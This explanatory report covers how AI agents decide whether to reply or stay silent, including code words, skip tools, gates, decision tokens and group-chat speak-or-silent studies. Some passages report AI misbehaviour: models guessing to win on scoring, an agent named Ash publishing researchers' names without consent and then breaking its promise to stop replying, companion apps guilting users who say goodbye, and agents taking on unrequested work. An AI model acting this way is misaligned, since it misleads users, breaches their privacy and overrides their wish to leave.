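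Early answers are not always mistakes, since a tentative answer can prompt the user to mention what is missing. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) criticises the original simulation because its users don't correct a model's wrong assumptions the way a real person might. In the snowball example, "three hours" is a good answer to the first few messages, and it might lead the user to say "but some of them melt". An agent deciding whether to stay silent at that point could not have known that another fact was coming.

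A model that must reply on every turn can still ask a question or say "Go on" instead of answering. But having to reply gives it a chance to answer too early, and a premature answer stays in the conversation history, where it can skew later replies. Whether the model answers too early depends largely on its training.

### Guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues give a simpler explanation for guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it picks a random date, and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as one that admits what it doesn't know, and developers who select or train models on such scores will favour guessing.

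A different scoring rule would remove the incentive to guess when unsure. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses three. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above *t*.

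Requiring a reply doesn't force a model to attempt an answer, because "I don't know" is also a reply. The requirement could still add some pressure to answer if models found it hard to reply any other way. But developers can train a model to admit ignorance instead, which is the aim of the "No Answer" training in *When Silence Is Golden*.

Letting the model stay silent would not remove the incentive to guess if tests gave no points for a blank reply, just as they give none for "I don't know". A guess would still have a higher expected score.

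Letting the agent say nothing would be a poor remedy in any case. A user who asks a factual question is owed an answer, and learns less from silence than from "I don't know".

### Failing to stop

In a short YouTube video, the creator HuskIRL asks GPT-5.2 to let him have the last word. The model promises several times to stay silent. When he says he is heading out, it replies that it is staying quiet.

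The promise has no effect on the software, which calls the model again when the next message comes in. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts and could post on Discord, a group-chat service. One agent, Ash, had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and kept rejecting Ash's proposed remedies until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to mute itself, so even an agent with perfect judgement would have failed.

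The slot explains much of the behaviour here, because each message triggered another call to the model. But the call produces words only because the model's training makes an empty reply very unlikely. The small Google model described earlier learned from nine examples to fall silent on request, with its slot unchanged. Changing either the software or the training might therefore have let HuskIRL have the last word.

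A model that is free to stay silent may still fail to do so. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) tests speech models that listen and produce audio at the same time, so they can speak without a message from the user or stay quiet indefinitely. In one test, the user said nothing for 100 seconds after the model's first answer. After one kind of additional training, the model Lychee-FD started speaking again nine times, while the original version and two others with different training stayed quiet. This was a single test item, but the comparison is clean because all four versions were equally free to stay silent. Across that training method's results, 42% of the model's turns during such silences responded to something the user had never said.

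The companies behind companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, also have a commercial reason to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes on six popular apps. About two in five used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, hinting at something interesting they were about to miss, or carrying on as if they hadn't said goodbye. In experiments with American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

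One of the six apps, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, though it also had to answer each goodbye. A compulsory reply can therefore be a plain farewell. But it guarantees the app one more message just as the user is trying to leave, and the company's aims and training determine how the app uses that message. The study doesn't establish whether the companies designed the tactics or the models learned them in training that rewarded longer conversations.

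### Two agents that answer each other

A person eventually ends a conversation, but two agents that each reply to every message they receive will keep going unless something outside the conversation stops them.

Shapira and colleagues first thought two of their agents had fallen into a loop by accident. The agents were replying back and forth on Discord, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose.

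In the first two attempts, the researchers asked Ash to monitor files. In the third, they had Ash contact another agent, Flux, to compare notes on recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes, it realised its mistake and ended the exchange. A researcher then instructed both agents to reply whenever the other posted, giving their thoughts and asking a follow-up question. That conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

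The nine-day conversation averaged fewer than 300 tokens an hour, which makes its length less alarming. The agents' instructions also required them to reply and ask another question each time, so the case shows how easily a person can set up a loop but provides little evidence about whether agents fall into one unprompted. The exchange with Flux is slight evidence that they don't, since it ended without help. In the longer conversation, however, the agents did move on to work that nobody had asked for, including a protocol for coordinating agents.

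Long exchanges between agents can also go wrong in ways that are harder to notice. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that take on their partner's role. In one example, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to talk like the hotel, and the hotel's agent then accepted the package that the customer's agent had proposed. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations of models, instructions and settings. Most were negotiations over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Depending on the model and setting, an agent took on its partner's role in 5% to 70% of conversations. This happened at turn 7.6 on average, although GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which did it least, usually did so around turns three and four.

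When the researchers made each agent state its role in a separate field before writing its message, the rate fell to about 9% in GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They didn't test this format on Gemini models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the highest rates to begin with, so the 70% and 9% figures are not directly comparable.

Compulsory replies probably have little to do with echoing. The agents had a tool for ending the conversation at any point, though they could not skip a turn. The format that greatly reduced echoing left them just as obliged to reply, and echoing varied enormously between models under the same rules. Having to reply may still increase echoing by prolonging conversations, since echoing became more likely as they went on. However, conversations with echoing were only slightly longer, at 9.6 turns compared with 8.7.

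Anthropic describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, its May 2025 report on testing. The copies talked for 30 turns with no task and nobody to stop them. They typically began with philosophical questions about consciousness, then thanked each other profusely, and ended with spiritual or poetic themes. Some late messages contained little besides emoji or blank space.

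People often thank each other before saying goodbye. These agents had to keep replying after the thanks, and their nearly blank messages look like attempts to let the conversation end, though that is only one interpretation. Having to reply might explain why they kept talking after they had run out of things to discuss, but it can't explain why they turned to cosmic unity in particular.

### Stopping them from outside

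Developers usually prevent endless exchanges with a turn cap or a stop phrase. With a turn cap, the surrounding program counts turns and ends the run at a fixed number. Shekkizhar and colleagues used a limit of 12 turns per agent. With a stop phrase, the program checks every message for an agreed piece of text, such as "TERMINATE", and stops passing messages along when it appears.

A cap always works if it covers the right loop, but it applies regardless of what the agents are saying. It will cut off a negotiation that is one message from agreement, and let two agents keep thanking each other until they reach the limit. A stop phrase is more responsive to the conversation, but it works only if the model writes it. Both methods end the whole exchange, while declining a turn does not.

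Developers don't always apply these limits properly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, less than 1% of the total, although a scanner can miss cases. Many popular agent toolkits include limits, but developers may leave them out, set them badly, or put them around the wrong part of the program.

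Hou and colleagues studied all kinds of repetition, including agents that keep calling the same tool. In one project, the program kept calling a model as long as the model requested web searches, and added each request to the history. The loop would end if the model stopped requesting searches, but nothing forced it to stop. A conversation that relies on a stop phrase has the same weakness.

### Is "Okay" as good as silence?

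If the trouble with compulsory replies comes from what models put in them, an agent could avoid most of it by sending a single word. This objection to silent agents is strong when there is one human user, because "Okay" doesn't guess at missing facts and shows the user that the message arrived.

There is some evidence that a minimal reply such as "Okay" would also keep misleading text out of the conversation history. Huang and colleagues replaced each of a model's earlier replies with the placeholder "[Response provided]", which has about as little content and so contained nothing to mislead the model later. On maths problems given in pieces, this recovered part of the accuracy that the models had lost.

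The objection fails when the other party is an agent that also has to answer. "Okay" is a message, so it triggers another one. The second agent replies "Great", the first replies "Thanks", and they can go on like this until they reach a turn cap. Each reply also requires a new model call, which usually processes the whole history again.

The problem with compulsory replies gets worse in a group. If three agents each answer every message from the other two, one message gets two replies, those get four, and the tenth round alone produces 1,024. Shorter replies take less compute, but the number of messages grows just as fast.

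A developer could make the software discard any message consisting only of "Okay". The two agents would then stop, but only because the software treated "Okay" as no reply. OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Flux, already did something similar for scheduled check-ins. When an agent found nothing that needed attention, it wrote "HEARTBEAT_OK" and the software suppressed the message. Ash had no equivalent when people kept writing to it.

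### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether a model may stay silent. The closest approach is to delete replies after the model has written them, but this still requires the model to reply. Zheng and colleagues changed the training but kept the reply compulsory. Their method skips empty replies when it selects intermediate turns to learn from, so it could not have taught the model when to be silent.

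Other studies change something else at the same time. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes a test that rejects any answer a model gives before it has asked a minimum number of questions. A rejection also signals that the model doesn't know enough yet, which might make it more careful regardless of the rule. *Proactive AI* (2026) mentions *When to Talk* and *Wait, I'm Still Talking!*, two earlier text systems that could wait. The second tries to predict whether someone who splits a thought across several short messages has more to send. Both systems add a mechanism for deciding when to speak, so comparing them with an ordinary chatbot would test that mechanism as well as the option of silence.

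A better experiment would compare several versions of one model. The first would have to reply to every message. The second could reply or send nothing. The third could reply or send a fixed "Go on", which would show whether silence has any advantage over a reply without content. The researchers could also run the first version with software that held back every message until the user had given all the necessary information, to show how much perfect timing could achieve.

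Offering the option would not be enough, because ordinary chat models almost never produce an empty reply. The researchers would need to train all three versions on the same conversations for the same length of time. At the points where waiting was best, the training examples would contain an ordinary reply for the first version, nothing for the second, and "Go on" for the third.

The researchers would also need to know where those points were. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) is a useful starting point. It has 423 conversations in which every user message is labelled to show whether the model has enough information to answer yet. In about a fifth of the original conversations, the user gives all the necessary information early, so a model can't do well just by waiting for the end. An agent that never spoke would never answer too early, so the researchers would have to count the times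 an agent stayed silent when it should have replied, as well as the times it spoke too soon.

At first, every version should receive the same user messages, so that any difference comes from the model. If the silent version and the "Go on" version did equally well, and both did better than the ordinary one, the harm would come from what models say rather than from having to reply. If the silent version did better than the "Go on" version, the compulsory message itself would be causing harm.

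The same three versions could then talk to copies of themselves, with a high turn cap. The "Go on" version should keep running until it reached the cap, while the silent one could stop sooner. It might also stop before the task was finished, so the researchers would need to check the results as well as the conversation's length.

Fixed messages can't capture how people react to a blank screen. Some users would wait, and others would repeat themselves or assume the system had crashed, which would change the conversation the model had to deal with. Finding out whether any gain in accuracy survived these reactions would require a final round with real users.

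## Ways for a text agent to send nothing

An agent can stay silent by returning an empty reply, but software can't easily tell a deliberate empty reply from a failed one, as the forum complaints about Gemini showed. Most working systems therefore have the model produce a silent output, which is a code word, tool call or token that the surrounding software treats as "send nothing". Others keep the model's text private unless the model takes an extra step to publish it, or use a second model to decide whether the main one runs.

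### Code words

Retell AI, which makes software for telephone agents, uses one of the simplest methods. Its undated guide, *Make the agent stay silent*, gives developers a line to add to the agent's instructions, telling the agent to reply exactly NO_RESPONSE_NEEDED if the caller says "hold on". The software recognises the code word, and the caller hears nothing.

Telling an agent to stay silent doesn't work without a filter to remove what the model writes in place of a reply. rare-sapphire's post on the forum of the voice-agent company Vapi, *Is there a way to have the agent listen to the conversation*, describes a note-taking agent told not to speak unless a caller asked it a question. It kept saying the word "silent" as people talked, presumably because the model had to write something and no filter removed it.

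OpenClaw, the software that ran Ash and Flux, uses the code word NO_REPLY in outside messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord. If the trip planner writes "Hold on, let me think" in one of these, the software does roughly this:

```
reply = run_model(history + "Hold on, let me think")

if reply is complete and trim(uppercase(reply)) == "NO_REPLY":
    send nothing
else:
    send(reply)
```

If the model writes NO_REPLY, the planner sees no new message and can carry on. If the model instead writes five things to consider about the route, the software sends them, as an ordinary chatbot would.

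According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, as it stood in November 2026, the code word "NO_REPLY" suppresses a message only if it is the entire reply, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. If the agent adds a full stop, the software treats the reply as ordinary text and the user sees it. If the code word stands alone on the first or last line of a longer reply, the software removes that line and sends the rest.

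OpenClaw's developers have changed how it handles replies that mix the code word with other text. An earlier change, *fix(auto-reply): land #31080 from @scoootscooob*, stripped the code word from messages such as a smiling emoji followed by NO_REPLY. Under the November rule, a code word on the same line as other text stays visible, so the user would apparently see that whole message. Neither rule is clearly better, because a loose rule can delete words that belong in the reply, for instance when a user asks what NO_REPLY means, while a strict one shows the code word whenever the agent tries to stay silent but makes a small mistake.

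Filtering is harder when the software streams a reply, displaying it while the model is still writing. NO_REPLY normally takes several tokens, so the user might see "NO" before the rest arrives. A filter can prevent this by holding back any opening that could still become the code word. Since "No" could also begin "No, the coast road is longer", the filter has to wait for the next few characters before releasing the text. Since version 2026.1.10, OpenClaw has suppressed streamed drafts that begin with the full code word. A separate change, OpenClaw's *Gateway*, dealt with shorter opening fragments.

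When an agent uses a code word to signal that it has nothing to send, the software must filter out that word on every route to the user. In February 2026, *fix(webchat): filter NO_REPLY token from streaming and final replies* (Robby, 2026) fixed a bug that made OpenClaw's web chat display the code word NO_REPLY as a message. The software already filtered the word on Telegram and Discord, but web chat streamed its text by a path that skipped the check.

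A code word lets the software distinguish deliberate silence from a failure to answer. When a reply is due and the model returns nothing, OpenClaw makes a limited attempt to recover an answer. If that fails, it posts a notice: "No answer was returned. Ask again if you still need one." If the model returns exactly NO_REPLY, the turn ends without a retry or a notice. When a reply is optional, an empty response also ends the turn quietly, but the software records it as empty rather than as NO_REPLY.

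In its web chat, OpenClaw also lets an agent respond with only an emoji reaction, such as a thumbs-up on the user's message. If the user writes "Hold on, let me think", a reaction may work better than "Okay" or no response, because it shows that the message arrived but gives the user nothing more to read.

### The skip tool

A tool call is a structured request from the model to the surrounding software, which normally carries it out and returns the result. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, offers a tool called skip_turn whose only effect is to keep the agent quiet. According to the company's undated documentation page, *Skip turn*, the agent should call it when the user says they need a moment, asks for a pause, or seems to need time to process information. Developers can replace this guidance with their own.

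If a user says "Hold on, let me think", the model would call skip_turn and could include a reason, such as ElevenLabs' example, "User requested time to think". The agent then waits until the user speaks again or another of the system's turn-taking conditions is met.

The request normally travels separately from the reply text, so the software doesn't have to search that text for a code word or prevent part of one from appearing on screen. The reason field also helps a developer reading the logs. If the model stays silent right after a direct question and gives the reason "User requested time to think", the developer can see that it made a mistake. With a bare NO_REPLY, the developer would have to guess why the model stayed silent. But the field is optional, and the model may write a plausible reason that had little to do with why it called the tool.

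A forgotten skip_turn has the same result as a forgotten code word, because the model's ordinary text goes to the user.

### Speaking only through a tool

OpenClaw can also reverse this default for group chats where most messages aren't meant for the agent, so that the agent has to call a tool to speak. In the November 2026 version, described in OpenClaw's *Ambient room events*, the agent reads messages that don't mention it and can update its memory, but its ordinary text stays private. To post in the room, it must call the message tool with the action "send".

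Suppose the trip planner is in a group chat with a friend and the agent, and writes "Hold on, let me think" without naming the agent:

```
result = run_model(history + "Hold on, let me think",
                   tools = [send_message, save_note])

keep result.text private
for each send_message call in result:
    post(call.text)
```

The model might write "They need a moment" as private text without calling the tool, so nothing appears in the room. It might also save a note that the planner is considering the coast road. But if the planner then asks the room how long that road takes, and the model writes "About three hours" without calling the tool, nobody in the room sees the correct answer.

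OpenClaw's *Configuration*, as it stood in October 2026, has a troubleshooting entry for this failure, in which someone mentions the agent, the room shows that it is typing, and no message arrives. This can happen when a developer has required the tool even for messages addressed to the agent. OpenClaw warns that some weaker models write an answer but don't send it. When a reply is due, the software prompts the model once more to either send a message or confirm that its silence was deliberate by answering exactly NO_REPLY. If the retry fails, the user gets the same "No answer was returned" notice.

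According to an older version of OpenClaw's documentation, the tool was required for all group replies by default. By May 2026, OpenClaw had made automatic posting the default for ordinary group requests, possibly because the models used the tool unreliably.

Configuration mistakes can also silence the agent. An agent with OpenClaw's "coding" set of tools has no message tool, so it can follow an ambient conversation indefinitely without speaking. If the room still requires a mention, messages without one never trigger the agent.

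A developer can get a similar effect with text alone. PocketArC, in *The Art of Silence*, had the model reason inside one pair of tags and put anything meant for the user inside another. Given the message "Thanks!", the model wrote that this was a natural end to the conversation and left out the response section, so the software sent nothing. The developer kept the reasoning and could treat a reply without it as a fault. But if the model wrote its reasoning and left out the response tags by mistake, the software would also send nothing.

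### A separate gate

In all these designs, the main model runs on every message, even when it sends nothing. A gate avoids this by deciding first whether to call the main model.

A fixed rule is the gate that needs the least computation. By default, OpenClaw requires a mention to trigger the agent in groups. In November 2026, its documentation was inconsistent about what happens to skipped messages. According to the page on messages, they were saved for later context, but according to the page on ambient events, the agent would have no record of them.

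elizaOS, a framework for building agents, uses a language model as its gate. In elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow*, an undated guide, the software saves each incoming message to memory before a small model chooses between responding, ignoring the message and stopping. If the decision is to ignore it, the software records that decision and ends the process. The agent can therefore find the message later, but it skips the step that extracts facts and updates relationships after a reply.

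In the published code for elizaOS, if the gate can't find a decision in the small model's output, it treats the result as a no. A formatting mistake therefore keeps the agent silent, even if the small model's decision was to speak. Direct messages aren't affected because they bypass the gate and go straight to the main model.

A gate can also pass along the reason for its decision. In *GroupGPT*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to read the last 20 messages and choose either to stay silent or to make one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or offering emotional support. The training examples included a written reason for each choice. A larger model, GPT-4o, wrote a reply only when the gate chose a contribution.

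Shen and colleagues estimated that, in a group with 1,500 messages a day, the gate would reduce input from about 2 billion tokens a year to 0.66 billion, or from roughly 3,650 tokens per message to 1,200. Thirty participants rated the full system's timing at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.11 for a version without the gate.

How much a gate saves depends on the share of messages it stops. If a call to the main model costs *C*, a call to the gate costs *G*, and the gate lets through a share *r* of messages, the average cost per message is *G* + *rC*. The gate therefore saves money only if *G*/*C* is less than 1 − *r*, the share it stops. For example, a gate that costs a fifth as much as the main model must stop more than a fifth of messages. If only one message in ten needs a reply, a perfect gate at that price cuts the average cost to 30% of *C*, but in a private chat where nine in ten need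 one, it raises the cost to 110%.

Real gates save less because they make mistakes. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tested small models as gates for other jobs. In one test, the gate decided whether a document search had found anything relevant enough to justify calling a language model. A perfect gate could have skipped at most 58% of the calls. Two real gates, set to limit wrongly skipped queries to 5%, skipped about 8% and 20%. In a second test, the gate let clearly harmless requests bypass a slower reviewer. It released 34% to 41% of them in about 0.3 seconds, but the total cost, including the gate's own tokens, fell by only 4.3%.

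A gate that sees less of the conversation than the main model may also be worse at deciding whether to reply. PocketArC switched from a gate to tags because the gate needed an extra call and lacked the context that the agents had.

Some gates produce a probability instead of a yes or no. *Teaching AI When to Stay Silent*, an undated post by mrwillcom, describes Shrug, a classifier built on an eight-billion-parameter model and trained on the author's chats. It estimates the probability that he would have written the next message. The application then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and replies if the number is below that probability. The author likes the occasional surprise this produces, because people are also inconsistent. But at a probability of 0.9, the agent would ignore one message in ten at random, which may be charming after a joke in a group but would be baffling after a direct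 question.

### A decision token before the reply

The main model's first token can also determine whether the agent replies. If that token means silence, generation stops. The application needs to check only that token, so it can't show the user part of a code word.

*Multi-Party Chat* (2023) describes an early attempt to train models to produce either a silence token or a character's next line in a three-way conversation. Silence was the right answer in two-thirds of the training examples, and models trained on all of them tended to always be silent. Even with most of the silent examples removed, the best version identified the next speaker correctly only 36.5% of the time, barely better than the baseline.

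In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) compared a decision token with a gate. They trained Llama 3 8B to produce either a silent token or a reply, and trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa-base, as the gate. When silence was right, Llama chose it 96.6% of the time and the gate 93.2%. The gate took 5.9 milliseconds per turn and used 0.47 gigabytes of memory, while Llama took 30.1 milliseconds for a one-token decision and used 15.47 gigabytes.

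These figures are weaker evidence for the gate than they seem. Half a gigabyte is too small to hold the eight-billion-parameter model that writes the replies, so a system that sometimes speaks needs additional memory for that model. The accuracy measure also counts only the turns where silence was right, so an agent that never spoke would score 100%.

What the model outputs when it decides to speak also matters. Nama and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same conversations. In one, the model chose between a silent token and a speak token. In the other, it produced either the silent token or the whole reply. With the speak token, Llama-3.1-8B missed 52% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 77% without it. It rarely spoke when it should have stayed silent, doing so in 4.4% of those turns with the speak token and 0.7% without it.

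Part of the difference may come from how probability is split among tokens. Suppose a model gives silence a probability of 40% and speech 60%. If speech has its own token, that token is more likely than silence. If the model has to start the reply itself, the 60% is split among "Actually", "I think", "The" and every other possible opening, so silence could be the most likely single token even though speaking is more likely overall.

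Developers can also instruct a model to produce a decision token, without special training. Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, has the model begin every response with one of three symbols. According to Pipecat's undated guide *Filter Incomplete Turns*, these mean that the user has finished, was cut off, or needs more time. In the last case, such as when the user says "Hold on a second", the software suppresses the response. After ten seconds by default, it prompts the model to check in, even if the user is still thinking. If the model omits the symbol, the software logs a warning and speaks the text anyway.

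*DuplexCascade* (2026) uses more specific tokens in a speech system built around a text model. One means that the user is still speaking, and another that the user has gone quiet and is probably thinking. Both end the model's output immediately, but a developer can tell from the token why the model stayed silent.

### Costs and default errors

| Design | Cost of staying silent | Can the agent update its memory? | Is a reason recorded? | If the model forgets the signal |
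|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code word | Main model reads the conversation and writes a few tokens | Yes | Not by default | It speaks |
| Skip tool | Main model reads the conversation and writes a tool call | Yes, if it has a tool for this | Optionally | It speaks |
| Reversed default | Main model reads the conversation and may write private text | Yes | Sometimes, in the private text | It stays silent |
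| Separate gate | Only the gate runs | The software can save the message, but the main model takes no notes | A label, score or written reason | Depends on the software; silence in elizaOS |
| Decision token | Main model reads the conversation and writes one token | Not if the token ends its output | Only what the token stands for | Usually it speaks |

A silent agent can still do useful work if the main model runs. For example, when a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw can have the agent save important details to disk before compressing the history, then end with NO_REPLY so that the user sees nothing. A gate that stays closed saves a call to the main model but rules out this kind of work.

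The right default depends on whether a reply is due. After a direct question, an unwanted silence is probably worse than an unwanted message, because the user may wait for an answer that never comes. That favours a code word or skip tool, since a model that fails to use it still answers. In a busy group chat, a needless message interrupts several people, while someone who wants a missing contribution can ask for it. That favours making silence the default and requiring an explicit action to send a message.

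OpenClaw combines the two. It posts replies to addressed messages automatically, but it can treat unaddressed group messages as ambient events, which the agent must call a tool to answer. In direct chats, it still accepts NO_REPLY but leaves the code word out of the model's instructions, so the model is unlikely to write it. elizaOS skips its gate for direct messages. Retell, ElevenLabs and Pipecat provide for a user who says "hold on", but they do so in spoken conversation. A person who types "Hold on, let me think" in a private chat will therefore probably still get a reply, even from software that can send nothing.

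## Deciding whether to speak in a group conversation

In a private chat, an agent is usually right to answer every message, because the user is nearly always talking to it. In a group, most messages are meant for somebody else. If Ana asks Ben whether he can drive on Saturday, an agent in the same chat should normally let Ben answer. An agent that replied to every message would write half of all the messages. An agent in a group therefore needs a way to stay silent, such as a code word or a decision token, and a way to decide when to use it.

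In speech, an agent can wait for a pause before deciding whether to talk, though groups pause often and few pauses are openings for the agent. Text chat lacks this cue. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper on agents that play the party game Werewolf, points out that a chat message is complete when it appears, so there is no end of turn to detect. The agent has to decide at every moment whether to contribute. Most researchers simplify this by having the agent decide once after each message.

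### The task and its scores

Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *Speak or Stay Silent*. Let *C<sub>t</sub>* = (*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u<sub>t</sub>*) be everything the group has said so far, with each utterance *u* coming from one of *N* speakers. When a pause follows *u<sub>t</sub>*, the model must choose SPEAK or SILENT for one participant *k*, who was not the last to speak. Any participant can be *k*, so recordings of ordinary people can supply training examples. When the system is in use, *k* is the agent.

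Suppose a stretch of conversation has 20 pauses, and the agent should speak at 5 of them and stay silent at the other 15. It speaks at 3 of the 5 and at 3 of the 15.

- The false-intervention rate is the share of the silent pauses at which the agent spoke, here 3/15, or 20%.
- The missed-intervention rate is the share of the speaking pauses at which it stayed silent, here 2/5, or 40%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of its success on the two kinds of pause, here (60% + 80%)/2, or 70%.

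Ordinary accuracy is misleading here. The agent chose correctly at 15 of the 20 pauses, or 75%, but an agent that never spoke would also score 75%. The silent agent's balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as for an agent that always spoke or decided by coin toss.

An agent can have a low false-intervention rate and still be annoying. This one spoke in only 20% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, but those moments were three times as common as the ones when it could help, so half of its six messages were unwelcome.

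### Learning from what people did next

Bhagtani and colleagues took 120,160 decision points from three sources: 11,900 from four-person design meetings, 8,970 from scripts of the sitcom *Friends*, and 99,290 from company earnings calls and financial presentations. The correct answer was SPEAK if participant *k* spoke next and SILENT otherwise.

They also sorted the points into four categories. In 24,307 cases, someone had addressed the participant directly, and in 35,089 the participant was part of the exchange and answered without being named. In the other two categories, the participant should stay silent. The participant was a bystander in 22,207 cases, and in 38,557 the others had mentioned the participant but were labeled as not expecting a reply.

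SPEAK is the right answer nearly half the time, far more often than it would be in a real group. In a four-person meeting, at most one of the three listeners speaks next, so silence should be right at least two-thirds of the time.

The researchers tested eight models with instructions alone, then trained the six open ones on the task. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Meetings | *Friends* | Earnings calls |
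|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.7% → 58.7% | 55.9% → 56.8% | 49.5% → 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% → 72.0% | 54.2% → 72.5% | 44.8% → 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.9% → 72.3% | 52.9% → 71.5% | 49.3% → 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% → 71.7% | 55.0% → 66.6% | 48.5% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3% → 71.9% | 51.5% → 65.1% | 42.6% → 69.3% |
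| Qwen3 8B | 56.0% → 71.5% | 50.7% → 69.3% | 42.7% → 60.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 64.45% on earnings calls was the best result without training. Most of the other models spoke too often. On *Friends*, Qwen3 4B replied every time someone addressed its character, but it stayed silent in only 6% of the cases where other speakers just mentioned the character. GPT-5.2 stayed silent in 19% of those cases. Repeating the instructions barely helped.

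Gemini often made the opposite mistake, staying silent when it should have spoken. On earnings calls, it correctly stayed silent as a bystander 91% of the time, but it answered only 30% of the time when it should have done so without being named. In meetings, it missed nearly half of the direct addresses.

Bhagtani and colleagues report that training raised balanced accuracy by up to 23 points. That fits Mistral's result on meetings, but their own figures show a gain of almost 27 points for Qwen3 4B on earnings calls. Mistral improved mainly by learning to stay silent. Its accuracy as a bystander in meetings rose from 15% to 86%, while its accuracy at joining in unprompted fell from 83% to 59%.

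Three people then judged 360 of the *Friends* examples, using the same information as the models. Their balanced accuracy was 60%, 65% and 66%, and they agreed with each other only moderately. Five of the six trained models scored about as well or better on the full *Friends* test.

### What the label leaves out

The three human judges did worst when a character had been mentioned but supposedly not addressed. They chose silence in only 28% of these cases, while the trained Llama model chose it in 69%. Llama seems more likely to have learned how the show's writers assign lines than to understand conversation better than the judges do.

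One published example shows the problem. Chandler finds a videotape with Monica's name on it in Richard's apartment. While Joey tries to work out what it is, Chandler tells him, by name, to think faster, and Joey gasps. Joey has no next line in the script, so the answer counted as correct is SILENT, and a judge who thought he might reply would be marked wrong. The example is categorized as one where the person is mentioned but not addressed, yet its attached explanation describes Chandler as talking to Joey.

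Even an accurate record of who spoke in a real conversation doesn't show who should have spoken. Sacks and colleagues described how, when nobody has selected the next speaker, whoever starts first gets the turn. A label based on that record treats silence as the only right choice for everyone else, although several of them might have had something useful to say. People also interrupt, ramble, and keep quiet out of shyness or deference to a boss, and an agent that copied them perfectly would do the same.

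An agent's role in the group also differs from that of an executive on an earnings call, who answers because it is part of the job, or a sitcom character, who answers to complete a joke. We can therefore learn little from either about when people would want an AI system to contribute.

Asking the model for reasons does not solve this problem. Bhagtani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to write a one-sentence reason before its choice, which raised its balanced accuracy on *Friends* from 66.6% to 68.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training reasons after seeing the right answers, so it could justify whatever happened in the script.

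The labels are most reliable for direct questions, where a reply is clearly expected. They are least reliable for uninvited contributions, but a group agent needs to judge well when to make these if it is to do more than answer when addressed.

### Too quiet or too talkative

Nama and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 group discussions that included an AI agent, rather than copying human behaviour. The discussions were based on questions and answers from the website Yahoo Answers, and each had two to six human speakers. After each human message, the agent either contributed or produced a silent token.

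This replaces one questionable label with another, since the right moment to speak is now defined as wherever GPT-4 Turbo put a contribution. The prompt asked for one to three contributions per discussion, so a fourth useful remark would count as an intrusion. The prompt also told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid having people address the agent except in follow-ups, yet Nama and colleagues present it as realistic that 86.2% of the contributions came without anyone addressing the agent.

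The results are more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting how an agent would do in a real group. Nama and colleagues published error rates for Llama 3.1 8B under four conditions. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates and the share of test cases in which silence was right, which was 87%.

| Training | Missed interventions | False interventions | Balanced accuracy | Share of its messages that intrude |
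|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 73.1% | 57% | 85% |
| On full replies | 76.8% | 0.7% | 61% | 17% |
| On a speak-or-silent token | 52.1% | 4.4% | 72% | 38% |
| Token, then reinforcement learning | 18.6% | 22.7% | 79% | 65% |

The four models trained on full replies missed between 74% and 79% of the turns they should have taken, and spoke in less than 1% of the others. A larger model hardly helped, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama still missed 74%. The two smallest models trained on the simpler token task, with one and three billion parameters, learned never to speak.

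The last method, reinforcement learning, has the model try each decision several times and favours the attempts that earn the most points. A correct choice earned one point and a wrong choice lost one. The model also earned a small bonus for speaking slightly early and 0.3 points for making the right kind of contribution, such as correcting a fact. A false intervention brought an extra penalty, on the grounds that interrupting and staying silent do different amounts of harm.

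Nama and colleagues credit this uneven scoring with making the model speak more, but the mix of training examples is a better explanation. Half of the examples called for speech, compared with 13% in the test, and without that balance the model soon stopped speaking altogether. A penalty for speaking can't have made the model speak more. Even a version scored only on right and wrong choices missed just 20% of the turns when it should have spoken, and it spoke on 21% of those when it should have stayed silent.
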